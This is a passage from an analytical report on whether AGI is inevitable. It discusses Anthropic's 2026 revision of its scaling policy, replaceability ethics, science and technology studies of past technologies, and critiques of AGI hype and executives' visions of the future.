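None of these cases allows for joint prevention. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the major powers will stop AGI altogether, in which case the risk from it is zero. If we stay out, the overall risk is 18%. If we enter and the chance of joint prevention falls to 2%, the risk is about 18.1%, so our entry would have to destroy most of that chance before it did net harm. But if the chance starts at 50%, a fall to 45% is enough to make entry a mistake. The argument therefore works best for people who already think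 coordination is nearly hopeless. (The sums also ignore whatever good AGI might do, which would count against stopping it.)

### Anthropic's policy revision of February 2026

The same argument applies when a company considers slowing down. If staying out would have left the field to less careful rivals, pausing later would too. Anthropic had tried to set a limit in advance. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

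Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

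Anthropic also explained what had gone wrong with the old policy. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Governments moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. And one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that the old policy would have required, such as security against the most capable state hackers. These are serious problems, though Anthropic itself says that the situation it feared, in which it pauses and reckless rivals race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

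The new policy uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other developers' systems impose anyway. This reasoning sets no limit on acceptable risk. In the worked example it favours building at a 15% risk of catastrophe because others would run 20%, and it would equally favour building at 50% if others would run 55%. The pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate did set a limit, and Anthropic has replaced it with some procedural requirements. When the company relies on marginal risk, it has to compare itself with competitors and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

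Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Neither situation covers two companies that are level with each other if neither can make that case. If both had Anthropic's policy, both would be free to continue, even if each sincerely preferred to stop. Only an agreement or a regulator could help them. Anthropic says in the policy that third-party governance of all frontier developers is probably the best answer, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to coordinate its pace.

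The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the change less favorably, saying that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first. The author asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

### Whether "someone else would have done it" is an excuse

Drago's essay is a reply to Mechanize, and he coined "technocalvinism" for the belief that technology is preordained and that people who speed it up are therefore blameless. The name comes from John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved and who is damned, though Calvin thought the damned were still to blame for their sins. Drago compares "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders", and holds that people remain responsible for their choices whatever their incentives.

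Drago also argues that people who truly believed in inevitability wouldn't need to do anything about it, yet Mechanize recruits engineers, just as Marx wrote pamphlets to bring about a revolution he thought was certain. This argument is weaker, because someone can think an outcome is certain and still care about when it happens or who gets there first. Drago has an interest of his own, too, since his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI meant to help workers rather than replace them.

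His label needs qualification when applied to Anthropic, which writes that it takes "full responsibility for our actions regardless" of the competitive environment. Anthropic is offering a justification, meaning that it claims building is the right thing to do. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies blame. The justification needs all four premises. People who say only that someone else would have done it are using the first two, which give them no reason to think that they did any good.

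Philosophers discussed this kind of replaceability long before AI companies did. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job in a weapons laboratory and says that if he refuses, it will go to someone who would do the research with more zeal. Someone who counts only consequences should probably tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as just one more factor to weigh. In 2014, however, William MacAskill used replaceability to defend idealists who take well-paid but morally controversial jobs so they can give the money away.

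George's case fits a researcher who takes an existing post at an AI company much better than it fits the founder of a new one. The laboratory has one vacancy, so George keeps the zealot out by taking it. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and Anthropic's about OpenAI, but each new company added a competitor while the older one carried on. Founders can therefore claim to have replaced a worse developer only to the extent that they overtake one, which happens 30% of the time in the worked example.

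Derek Parfit gave a reason to doubt that replaceability can remove blame at all. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that were a good excuse, neither would have done wrong, although together they murdered a man. If five companies build AGI and it goes badly, each may be able to say truthfully that the other four would have built it anyway. But the five could have stopped together, or asked governments to stop them. It seems fair to judge each company's sincerity by what it did to make such a stop possible. Anthropic's new policy requires the company to report on this, which counts in the policy's favour, even if reporting an effort is easier than making a good one.

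### Wang's "lazy thinking"

In November 2026 one of the people building superintelligence criticised the argument in public. Alexandr Wang leads Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 22 November, the day after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help, Wang posted on X that superintelligence was arriving. He went on to describe "a particular form of lazy thinking" in the AI industry, according to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*. The lazy thought was that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. Wang thought much more was at stake, including whether people would hand society over to AI. (Mathematicians were still checking the proof.)

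He was more explicit the next day in a second post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and that leadership mattered more than ever. He cited as evidence Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and the accord on superintelligence it had signed with its peers. He added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of having AI improve itself. That rule would probably suit Meta, which makes its money from consumers, better than it would suit companies further ahead in automating AI research.

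Meta is still trying to build superintelligence. Wang did not announce a halt in his posts, and TheWrap reports that he asked the industry to leave the "default path" for one that gives people more agency. He seems to think that people can choose what kind of superintelligence they get, and perhaps how fast, rather than whether to have it. A company can consistently deny that a technology is inevitable and still build it, but it then gives up the first premise of the argument that OpenAI and Anthropic started from. If superintelligence is avoidable, Meta can't defend its work by saying that others would have done it anyway, and has to show that a world with superintelligence is worth the risk of creating it.

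## How science and technology studies answer technological determinism

Wang's remark that "this path is not inevitable" is much the same as what STS scholars have said about other technologies since the late 1970s. Their evidence comes mostly from detailed histories of single machines. These histories show long disputes over what counted as a better design, and sometimes a promising design that lost because powerful people preferred another. If determinism were right, they should instead show a series of designs, each plainly better than the last.

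### The bicycle

The best-known of these histories comes from *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. They started from a rule that sociologists of science had adopted, called symmetry, which says to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. For example, in 1903 a French physicist announced the discovery of N-rays, which turned out not to exist. A sociologist who attributes belief in N-rays to national pride can't then say that people believed in X-rays simply because X-rays are real. Pinch and Bijker extended the rule to machines. They argued that "it worked better" doesn't explain why a design won, because people first had to agree on what working meant.

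The standard bicycle of the 1870s was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn, and the rider sat very high up. Pinch and Bijker's method begins by identifying the relevant social groups, each made up of people who see the machine in the same way. For the Ordinary, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists bicycle producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and "anti-cyclists", who wanted bicycles off the roads.

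These groups disagreed about what the machine was, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretive flexibility. Young men with money and nerve found the Ordinary fast and thrilling, and the danger was part of the appeal. Women in long skirts and older men saw a machine likely to throw them headfirst. The two views led to different designs. Makers who cared about speed enlarged the front wheel, while others moved the saddle back, built tricycles, or used a chain to drive the rear wheel so that both wheels could be small.

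The last step is closure, when the disagreement ends and one design comes to seem obvious. Sometimes a maker just announces that the problem is solved, as when advertisements promised "almost absolute safety" on a lower bicycle called the Facile. Sometimes a design succeeds by solving a different problem. UMSL's lecture notes *The Social Construction* give the air tyre as an example. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and vibration didn't bother sporting cyclists. But it also turned out to be faster, which won them over. After 1898 people took the diamond frame and air tyres for granted. Pinch and Bijker therefore treat the invention of the modern bicycle as a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898.

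This is good evidence against Heilbroner's "one and only one grand avenue of advance", at least at the level of design. But the air tyre also shows a limit of the social explanation. Cyclists chose speed as the test, but neither their preferences nor advertising could make a slower tyre win races. The anti-cyclists, who lost, were the only group that wanted no bicycles at all, which makes them the closest parallel in this history to people who want no AGI.

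### Refrigerators and machine tools

Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman collected studies of this kind in *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985). They gave more weight than Pinch and Bijker did to money, the state and existing technology. In one chapter, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why American refrigerators hum. The hum comes from the motor and compressor in an electric refrigerator. A gas refrigerator uses a small flame instead and has almost no parts that make noise or wear out. Cowan argued that the electric version won largely because companies such as General Electric, which also profited from selling equipment to power stations, could spend far more on developing and promoting it than the gas refrigerator's backers could.

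The most political of the classic cases is the historian David Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), a study of the automation of machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut metal into parts. Skilled machinists ran these tools by hand to make small batches of many different parts, so the challenge was to automate the tools without limiting each one to a single job.

Engineers found two ways to automate machine tools. General Electric and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part while the system recorded the machine's motions on magnetic tape, and the machine then replayed the tape to make identical parts. In numerical control, the other method, a programmer turned the engineering drawing into mathematics and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Noble calls record-playback a "multiplier of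 skill" because it still relied on the machinist's knowledge, whereas numerical control was a way to do without it.

Noble shows that the market at first had little to do with numerical control's success. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did most of the research. Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million on the technology. MIT and the air force campaigned for years to interest manufacturers, but only one machine-tool builder invested its own money. So the air force created a market by paying to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories, and by paying the contractors to learn to use them. It also pushed the industry to adopt a programming language called APT, which was flexible but needed big computers and highly skilled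 programmers. According to Noble, this held back simpler languages for a decade, and smaller firms, which made up 83% of the industry in 1971, struggled to afford the technology.

Noble's second explanation is managerial control. With record-playback, the person who knew how to make the part stayed on the shop floor and could influence the pace of work, whereas numerical control moved planning to the office. Noble thought managers wanted this, and he considered it no coincidence that a technology developed under the management of large firms strengthened both the firms and their managers. The blog post *The politics of programming* adds that General Electric and Westinghouse never gave another alternative, Specialmatic, a chance, so numerical control was "declared the victor before competition even began".

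The evidence about military funding is stronger than the evidence about motive. Record-playback could copy only what a machinist could already cut, and Parsons began with shapes that were very hard to cut by hand. An air force that wanted faster aircraft had reason to prefer numerical control even if it had no interest in weakening machinists.

Noble expanded the essay into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984), which had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. In the *New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that the large aerospace bureaucracies Noble had studied accounted for less than 10% of numerically controlled machines. Most were in small job shops, where he thought they raised workers' skills. James Fallows, also in the *Review*, admired the history but was less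 persuaded by its implication that automation "almost inevitably" oppresses workers. In effect, he accused a leading critic of determinism of being a determinist about automation's effects. Noble had been more careful in the 1979 essay, where he wrote that the outcome also depends on struggles on the shop floor and often differs from what the designers expected.

The case bears on Mechanize's claim that AI can't remain a tool for human workers. Record-playback was such a tool, and it lost to numerical control, which was meant to replace the worker's skill, but only after a government had funded numerical control for years. Barnett and colleagues could reply that numerical control would have won eventually, since record-playback always needs a machinist to make the first part. They may be right, but that could have happened decades later, with cheaper machines and machinists doing more of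 the programming.

### Technological momentum

If people can choose between designs, it is puzzling that so many feel they have no choice. The historian Thomas Hughes, who worked mostly on electric power, attributed this feeling to a system's age. People can shape a young system fairly freely. As it grows, it gains investors, suppliers, trained engineers and customers who have organised their affairs around it, and it begins to shape people more than they shape it. Hughes called this technological momentum.

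One of Hughes's first examples of technological momentum, from 1969, was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia at very high pressure. After the war it had costly plant and engineers skilled in high-pressure chemistry, so it used the same skills to make methanol and then petrol from coal. Petrol from coal cost much more than petrol from oil. In December 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had joined by then, signed an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed the company a price for its petrol. Hughes argued that the momentum of the technology helps to explain the bargain. IG Farben had spent too much to abandon the process easily, even though Germany had no technical need to make petrol from coal.

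AI is gathering momentum of this kind quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The total includes some warehouses and offices, but data centres account for most of the growth. The $62 million that the military spent on numerical control, roughly $750 million at today's prices, equals about nine hours of this spending. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a big nuclear reactor. Lenders, chipmakers, electricity companies and towns that collect taxes from these sites now have a reason to want AI to keep growing.

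However, most of this momentum is behind selling AI services, and AGI is only one thing the companies might do with the equipment. A government could forbid the training of more capable models and still let the owners of data centres earn money by running existing ones. Many investors would lose money because they paid for growth, but much less than if the data centres had to close. Investors also have to keep renewing their commitment, because an AI company must replace most of its chips within several years to stay competitive, whereas a dam produces electricity for a century. Hughes did not think momentum was irresistible. American carmakers had decades of it behind large cars, until the oil embargo of 1973 and new regulations pushed them to change course.

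### The Collingridge dilemma

Momentum would matter less if people knew early on which technologies to avoid. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that they usually don't. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harms well enough to justify the change. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

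Leaded petrol is a good example. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s, and when governments set about removing it in the 1970s, refiners and carmakers had designed their plants and engines around it. The last country to stop selling it for cars, Algeria, did so in 2021. (Some doctors had warned about lead from the beginning, so ignorance was not the whole problem.)

The dilemma fits AI fairly well. When Altman emailed Musk in 2015, a small number of researchers were working towards AGI, and a modest change in funding or regulation might have slowed them considerably. But nobody could have shown a legislature what large language models would do ten years later. Regulators now have far more evidence, but they face companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

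Collingridge described people as learning about a technology's harms late, but with AI they may not learn in time at all. Anthropic's ambiguous test results are an early sign of this. If the harm is losing control of an AGI, the conclusive evidence would be the loss of control itself. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can correct cheaply. He distrusted projects with huge units, long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and a 946-megawatt data centre fits that description.

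Neither Hughes nor Collingridge gives much support to the strong inevitability claim, since both describe control as getting harder and more expensive, not impossible. Their accounts do suggest that whether people could prevent AGI depends on when they try. A joint decision to stop would have meant giving up very little in 2010, would mean giving up a great deal now, and will probably mean giving up more in 2030. People who want to wait for better evidence before deciding whether to stop will therefore probably find it harder to stop once they have that evidence.

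### The critics of the critique

Some of the sharpest criticism of this work came from inside STS. Langdon Winner attacked social constructivism in his 1993 paper "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". He complained that constructivists carefully explained how a technology came about but lost interest in what it did to people. In his view, they studied the groups that took part in the design and neglected both the people who had no say and the options that nobody powerful put forward. He also thought they ignored deeper economic and cultural causes and refused to judge whether a technology was good or bad.

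Winner's point about missing groups is a serious one for AI. Under the method, a group is relevant when it explicitly gives the machine a meaning. A farmer who has never heard of AGI gives it no meaning, but could lose her livelihood or her life to it. In 2002 Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman made a similar objection in *The Social Construction of Technology*, and proposed adding ideas from political economy to explain why some groups have more influence than others. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* returned to the bicycle and criticized Pinch and Bijker for separating the development of a technology from its wider social context. These objections apply more strongly to the bicycle study than to Noble's essay, which is about power throughout.

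Sally Wyatt worried that her colleagues believed they had defeated determinism. In *Technological Determinism is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism* (2008), she pointed out that managers, politicians and ordinary people still talk as determinists, whatever sociologists publish. She objected to determinism because it leaves no room for human choice and "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use" (quoted in STS Infrastructures, *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?*, 2019). But she thought STS scholars should study it instead of hoping it would disappear. She distinguished the determinism that employers use to justify cutting jobs from the kind that historians use as a method when they start with a technology and look for its effects. She also suggested that STS scholars are secretly determinists, because they would have nothing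 to study if technology didn't shape society.

Dafoe went further and defended part of technological determinism. He argued that scholars mostly used the term dismissively, and so neglected claims that deserved an answer. Lawson similarly complained that the general agreement that determinism must be wrong "obscures a problem" with how scholars treat technology. Dafoe's account of military and economic competition is part of a broader theory he calls sociotechnical selectionism, which also accommodates constructivist views. In this theory, people come up with many designs, and where competition is weak, the tastes and interests of whoever is in charge can decide which one is adopted.

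Noble's case of machine tools fits this theory. The Cold War gave the air force a pressing need for complicated aircraft parts, so competition helps explain why automation came when it did. But the air force paid its contractors their costs plus a profit, so they had little reason to care what the machines cost. That protection from the market is a large part of why such an expensive design won. An AI company today faces much stiffer competition than those contractors did, which is a reason to expect it to have less freedom over design than Noble found.

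The technology researcher danah boyd (2024) argues in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* that critics of technology can be determinists too. She defines determinism as the belief that "if x, then y", where x is a technology and y an outcome. By this definition, "social media will destroy democracy" is just as determinist as the promise that social media will connect the world. She thinks inventors and critics both fall into this habit because investors reward confident promises, while newspapers and funders reward confident warnings. She prefers to think in probabilities. A new bridge, for example, makes some futures for a city more likely and others less likely, but doesn't determine which one happens.

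This is sensible advice, but the definition is too broad. Someone who puts the chance of disaster from AI at 60%, or even 95%, is already thinking in probabilities. boyd is also writing mainly about the effects of technology, and her advice leaves open whether anybody could have declined to build it. Her model of good practice is a doctor who tries a treatment, watches the patient and adjusts. That works when mistakes are small enough to learn from, and people who fear AGI doubt they will be. She is more convincing when she asks why so few institutions are measuring whether the predicted disruptions happen.

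### Another design, or none

The case studies show that people could have had different machines, and could have had them at different times. The losing refrigerator kept food cold, and the losing machine tool cut metal automatically. We can't be confident that the winning designs were the only ones that could have succeeded. Noble's evidence also suggests that public money can speed up one design and hold back its rivals by a decade.

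The classic studies of bicycles, refrigerators and automatic machine tools don't establish that people could have avoided these technologies altogether. In each case the alternative was another way of doing the same job. This is partly because a historian who wants to explain why a machine looks the way it does has to start with a machine that exists, so the studies leave out technologies that nobody built. They could not have found a whole class of technology that people successfully refused, even if there were many such classes.

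Studies of how one design beat another have limited bearing on whether AGI is inevitable, because AGI is defined by what it can do, whatever its design. If the high-wheeled Ordinary had beaten the safety bicycle, people would still have been cycling. Similarly, showing that another approach could have beaten language models would not show that AGI could have been avoided.

The findings about design still matter to anyone worried about AI. Some designs for AGI may be much easier to inspect and correct than others, and if money and institutions determine which one gets built first, governments and companies have a choice to make even if AGI is certain. But people who want AGI never to exist need evidence from technologies that people could have built but didn't.

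## AGI as a publicly promoted vision of the future

Scholars who study AGI mostly have to work with what people say about it, whereas the historians who studied bicycles and machine tools could start from existing machines. Many AGI scholars use an STS concept, the sociotechnical imaginary, which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in *Containing the Atom* (2009), a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes Jasanoff's later definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people hope to reach through science and technology.

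A collectively held vision is shared by more than one person, but the collective can still exclude many people. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries*, a study of the South Korean town of Buan, compares how nuclear experts, environmental activists and residents talked about a planned nuclear waste repository between 2003 and 2005. The residents' own ideas of a good future had little influence on nuclear policy.

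Institutions stabilise a vision when they build it into laws, budgets and organisations, so that it no longer depends on one leader's enthusiasm. In 1972 President Park Chung Hee gave South Korea an authoritarian constitution with a new clause on promoting science and technology for economic development.

Leaders perform a vision when they present it to an audience, as President Eisenhower did in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. Syngman Rhee, South Korea's first president, spoke at an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul in 1956. A physicist later recalled Rhee asking him in 1957 whether the country could build atomic bombs. That conversation may be evidence of Rhee's motives, but it wasn't part of the public vision because it was private.

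An imaginary differs from a forecast in presenting a future as desirable. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, says that imaginaries describe futures people could attain and prescribe those they ought to attain. Public support for such a vision can outlast the evidence for it. In 2005, the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-Suk was revealed to have fabricated his results on cloned stem cells. Many South Koreans had seen his work as the country's route to new industries, and in one poll nearly 70% still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the technology.

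Jasanoff and Kim found that the United States and South Korea had linked nuclear power to the nation's future in very different ways. The US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control unless somebody contained it. The South Korean government promised "atoms for development". The two countries then responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement. In 1975 South Korea capped liability for nuclear accidents at 3 billion won, about $6.2 million. By 2001 it had raised the cap to 50 billion won, still far below the American total of $10 billion.

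Reactors obey the same physics in both countries, so physics can't explain why the visions differed. But both countries built reactors, so this comparison has the same limit as the classic studies of design. It shows that people can give one technology different purposes, but not whether they could have gone without that technology.

The closest equivalent for AI is a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise. It found that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI in policy documents as inevitable and disruptive, though they attached different cultural, political and economic hopes to it.

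### Two essays by chief executives

Governments promoted the nuclear visions, and Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that private companies now do the same for AGI. Barkett analyzed two essays that chief executives published on their personal websites in autumn 2024: Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about a thousand words) and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about ten times as long). The method was critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that examines what a text includes, what it omits, and how its wording relates to the writer's position.

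According to Barkett, both essays rely on the same four moves. The first is that the author says he is not a prophet and then makes prophecies. Amodei writes that he is often "turned off" by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, but then suggests that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five or ten, and double the human lifespan. The second is to present AGI as the next stage of history. Altman, for example, traces a path from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age.

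The third move is to admit a risk and quickly present it as part of the good news. Altman concedes that jobs will change, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. The last is to make the company seem indispensable without advertising it. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice, but readers can see that the future he describes needs a company like his.

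Barkett sees the companies as rivals with different cultures and attitudes to risk, and so attributes the similarity of their essays partly to the position they share. Two essays in the same genre, published within weeks of each other, are limited evidence for this. The companies' cultures also aren't so separate, since Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Barkett allows that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the resemblance, and suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next. Alexandr Wang's posts from Meta, which deny that the path is inevitable, would be an interesting case, though they wouldn't refute Barkett, who limits the claim to companies that put safety at the centre of their public image.

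The evidence that the essays present AGI as inevitable is also uneven. It is good for Altman, but for Amodei, Barkett relies mostly on a passage about democracy and the rule of law. Amodei writes there that humanity was already heading towards them, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". He is hedging a claim about political values, and he presents AI only as a way to reach them faster.

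### Altman on melting sand

Barkett's method is clearest in the reading of one sentence, in which Altman sums up the history of computing. Altman writes that after thousands of years of progress "we have figured out how to melt sand", mix in impurities, arrange the result precisely into computer chips, run energy through it, and end up with systems that can create ever more capable AI. He thinks this could prove "the most consequential fact about all of history so far".

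The "we" in this sentence is all of humanity, although only a handful of companies train the largest models. "Figured out" describes a discovery, but much of what happened was spending, such as Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. Because Altman starts with sand, the steps that follow look like a natural process. Barkett compares the effect to water finding its way to the sea, which is nearly the same image as the stream in Mechanize's essay. Altman also calls the outcome a "fact", which, unlike a decision, invites no debate. Elsewhere in his essay, he reduces decades of rival research programmes and investments to "deep learning worked".

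Altman's sentence leaves out the decisions people made. Over the past decade, a few companies and their investors have chosen to spend many billions of dollars on chips and on training larger models, and they plan to spend more. This account is as true as Altman's, but it prompts readers to ask whether the companies and investors should be spending the money. If humanity as a whole has made a discovery, no company has to justify a decision. The only question left is how to handle the discovery, and the head of OpenAI sounds like an obvious authority on that.

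Barkett is especially concerned that nobody elected these authorities, and contrasts them with the states that Jasanoff and Kim studied, which had some democratic accountability. That description fits South Korea under Park poorly, because his government was authoritarian. But the concern about companies doesn't depend on the contrast, because undemocratic governments wouldn't make companies any more accountable.

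Barkett's objection that "deep learning worked" makes the technology sound like gravity is less fair. The result was a bit like gravity, in that investors could choose to pay for larger neural networks but had no control over whether those networks would perform better. Plenty of well-funded bets on technology have failed. Barkett's analysis is most useful when it separates people's decision to try something from what they found when they tried it.

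### Promises that are hard to check

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain how a technology with no agreed definition can attract so much money. The paper is theoretical. It draws on statements and documents from prominent figures in AGI and sorts them by the nine kinds of uncertainty they create. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics.

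Ordinary hype tends to collapse when a product disappoints. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise and the excitement can continue. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the claims that sustain deep hype "sociotechnical fictions", products of the imagination that borrow the credibility of science and circulate as if they were facts. The promise of AGI is vague. OpenAI, for example, talks about AGI that benefits all of humanity, but it reportedly agreed with Microsoft on a financial definition, under which AGI arrives when it generates at least $100 billion in profits.

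Some forecasts of AGI are easier to check than the theory of deep hype suggests. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and in June 2025 Demis Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. If nothing like AGI exists by 2035, Hassabis will have been wrong and Legg will look too optimistic. Amodei's 2024 forecast that AGI could come as early as 2026, or much later, fits the theory better because it is harder to check.

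The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, focuses more on how people use the promise of AGI. Its chapter on AGI draws on company statements, news reports and surveys, without a formal method for analysing them. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because the goal is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other goal. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people aren't organised well enough to solve climate change, so AGI offers the best chance of solving it.

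AI Now argues that talk of AGI brings companies investment and gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI that already exists. People with practical knowledge lose out, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI. In a debate about AGI, they become bystanders to a great transformation instead of advisers on how to carry it out.

Schmidt's argument could be right, but it depends on much more than the claim that AGI is inevitable. AGI would have to arrive soon enough to matter for the climate, and someone would have to explain how it would overcome the political obstacles that everyone else has failed to overcome. The strong inevitability claim includes no date, so it can't justify any particular amount of emissions today.

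### Believers, skeptics and people who want a halt

The idea that technological change is inevitable predates AGI's promoters. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it through more than a century of writing about technology and examines what each writer had to assume. The paper calls people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, are certain it will happen, while weak ones, such as Nick Bostrom, think it likely. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-range forecasts but expect growth to level off. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

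Fisher and Severini think the camps differ on three questions: whether something non-biological can be intelligent (and how we would know), how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stagnate. Both camps have made embarrassing forecasts. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The skeptic Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected use to stop growing at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

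Fisher and Severini conclude that these are philosophical disagreements which science may never fully settle, and that anyone who expects AGI soon has a heavy burden of argument. They make that burden heavier than it needs to be. If AGI is defined by what it can do, a machine that did nearly all intellectual work would count, whether or not philosophers agreed that it was truly intelligent. AGI also doesn't require exponential progress, since steady progress could produce it later. Their two camps also don't match the sides in the dispute over inevitability. Someone who wants a permanent ban on AGI may agree with Kurzweil about how much AGI would change the world, and disagree only about whether people can refuse it.

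Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos about AI, including the views of people who want to refuse it. They examined the future hoped for or feared in each text, who holds power in that future, what role science plays, and how much people can do to change course. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants faster progress and less regulation. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is mainly concerned with harm that AI already does to marginalised people.

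They found deterministic thinking in all three. Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but treats free markets as the only way to achieve prosperity. MIRI sees catastrophe as virtually certain without a global "off switch". DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities take control of research, though it is the only one that makes refusing to build harmful technology a principle.

"Deterministic" is the wrong word for most of this. MIRI says disaster will follow unless governments act, and it asks them to act, which would be pointless if it thought the future was fixed. Its position is close to what this report calls the conditional claim. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves write that each group sees the future as predetermined if its own remedy isn't adopted, but a future that depends on a remedy isn't predetermined. Their stronger criticism is that each manifesto offers a single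 remedy and treats every other policy as hopeless.

Their comparison also shows that a call to halt AI is itself a vision of the future, not just the bare facts without the companies' rhetoric. MIRI's proposal gives power to governments, international bodies and the experts who advise them, and critics can fairly ask who would control the off switch and what they might do with it. But this vision lacks much of what Jasanoff's definition requires. Advocates of a halt perform it in public, yet no major government has written a permanent halt into its laws or budgets, while the companies' vision is backed by data centres.

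Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer what they call pragmatic governance, which judges policies by their observable results. This is also a vision of the future, because it assumes that regulators will see harm in time to correct it. MIRI's main claim is that regulators won't see the harm from superintelligence in time.

### Whether the analysis tests the claim

None of these studies can show that AGI is not coming. Altman and Amodei benefit when people believe that AGI will transform the world, but that belief may still be true.

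Belsunces Gonçalves claims that AGI works as a sociotechnical fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". Reading executives' statements can't establish that AGI is infeasible. The paper cites researchers who think current methods can't produce AGI, but also two who think language models have already achieved it.

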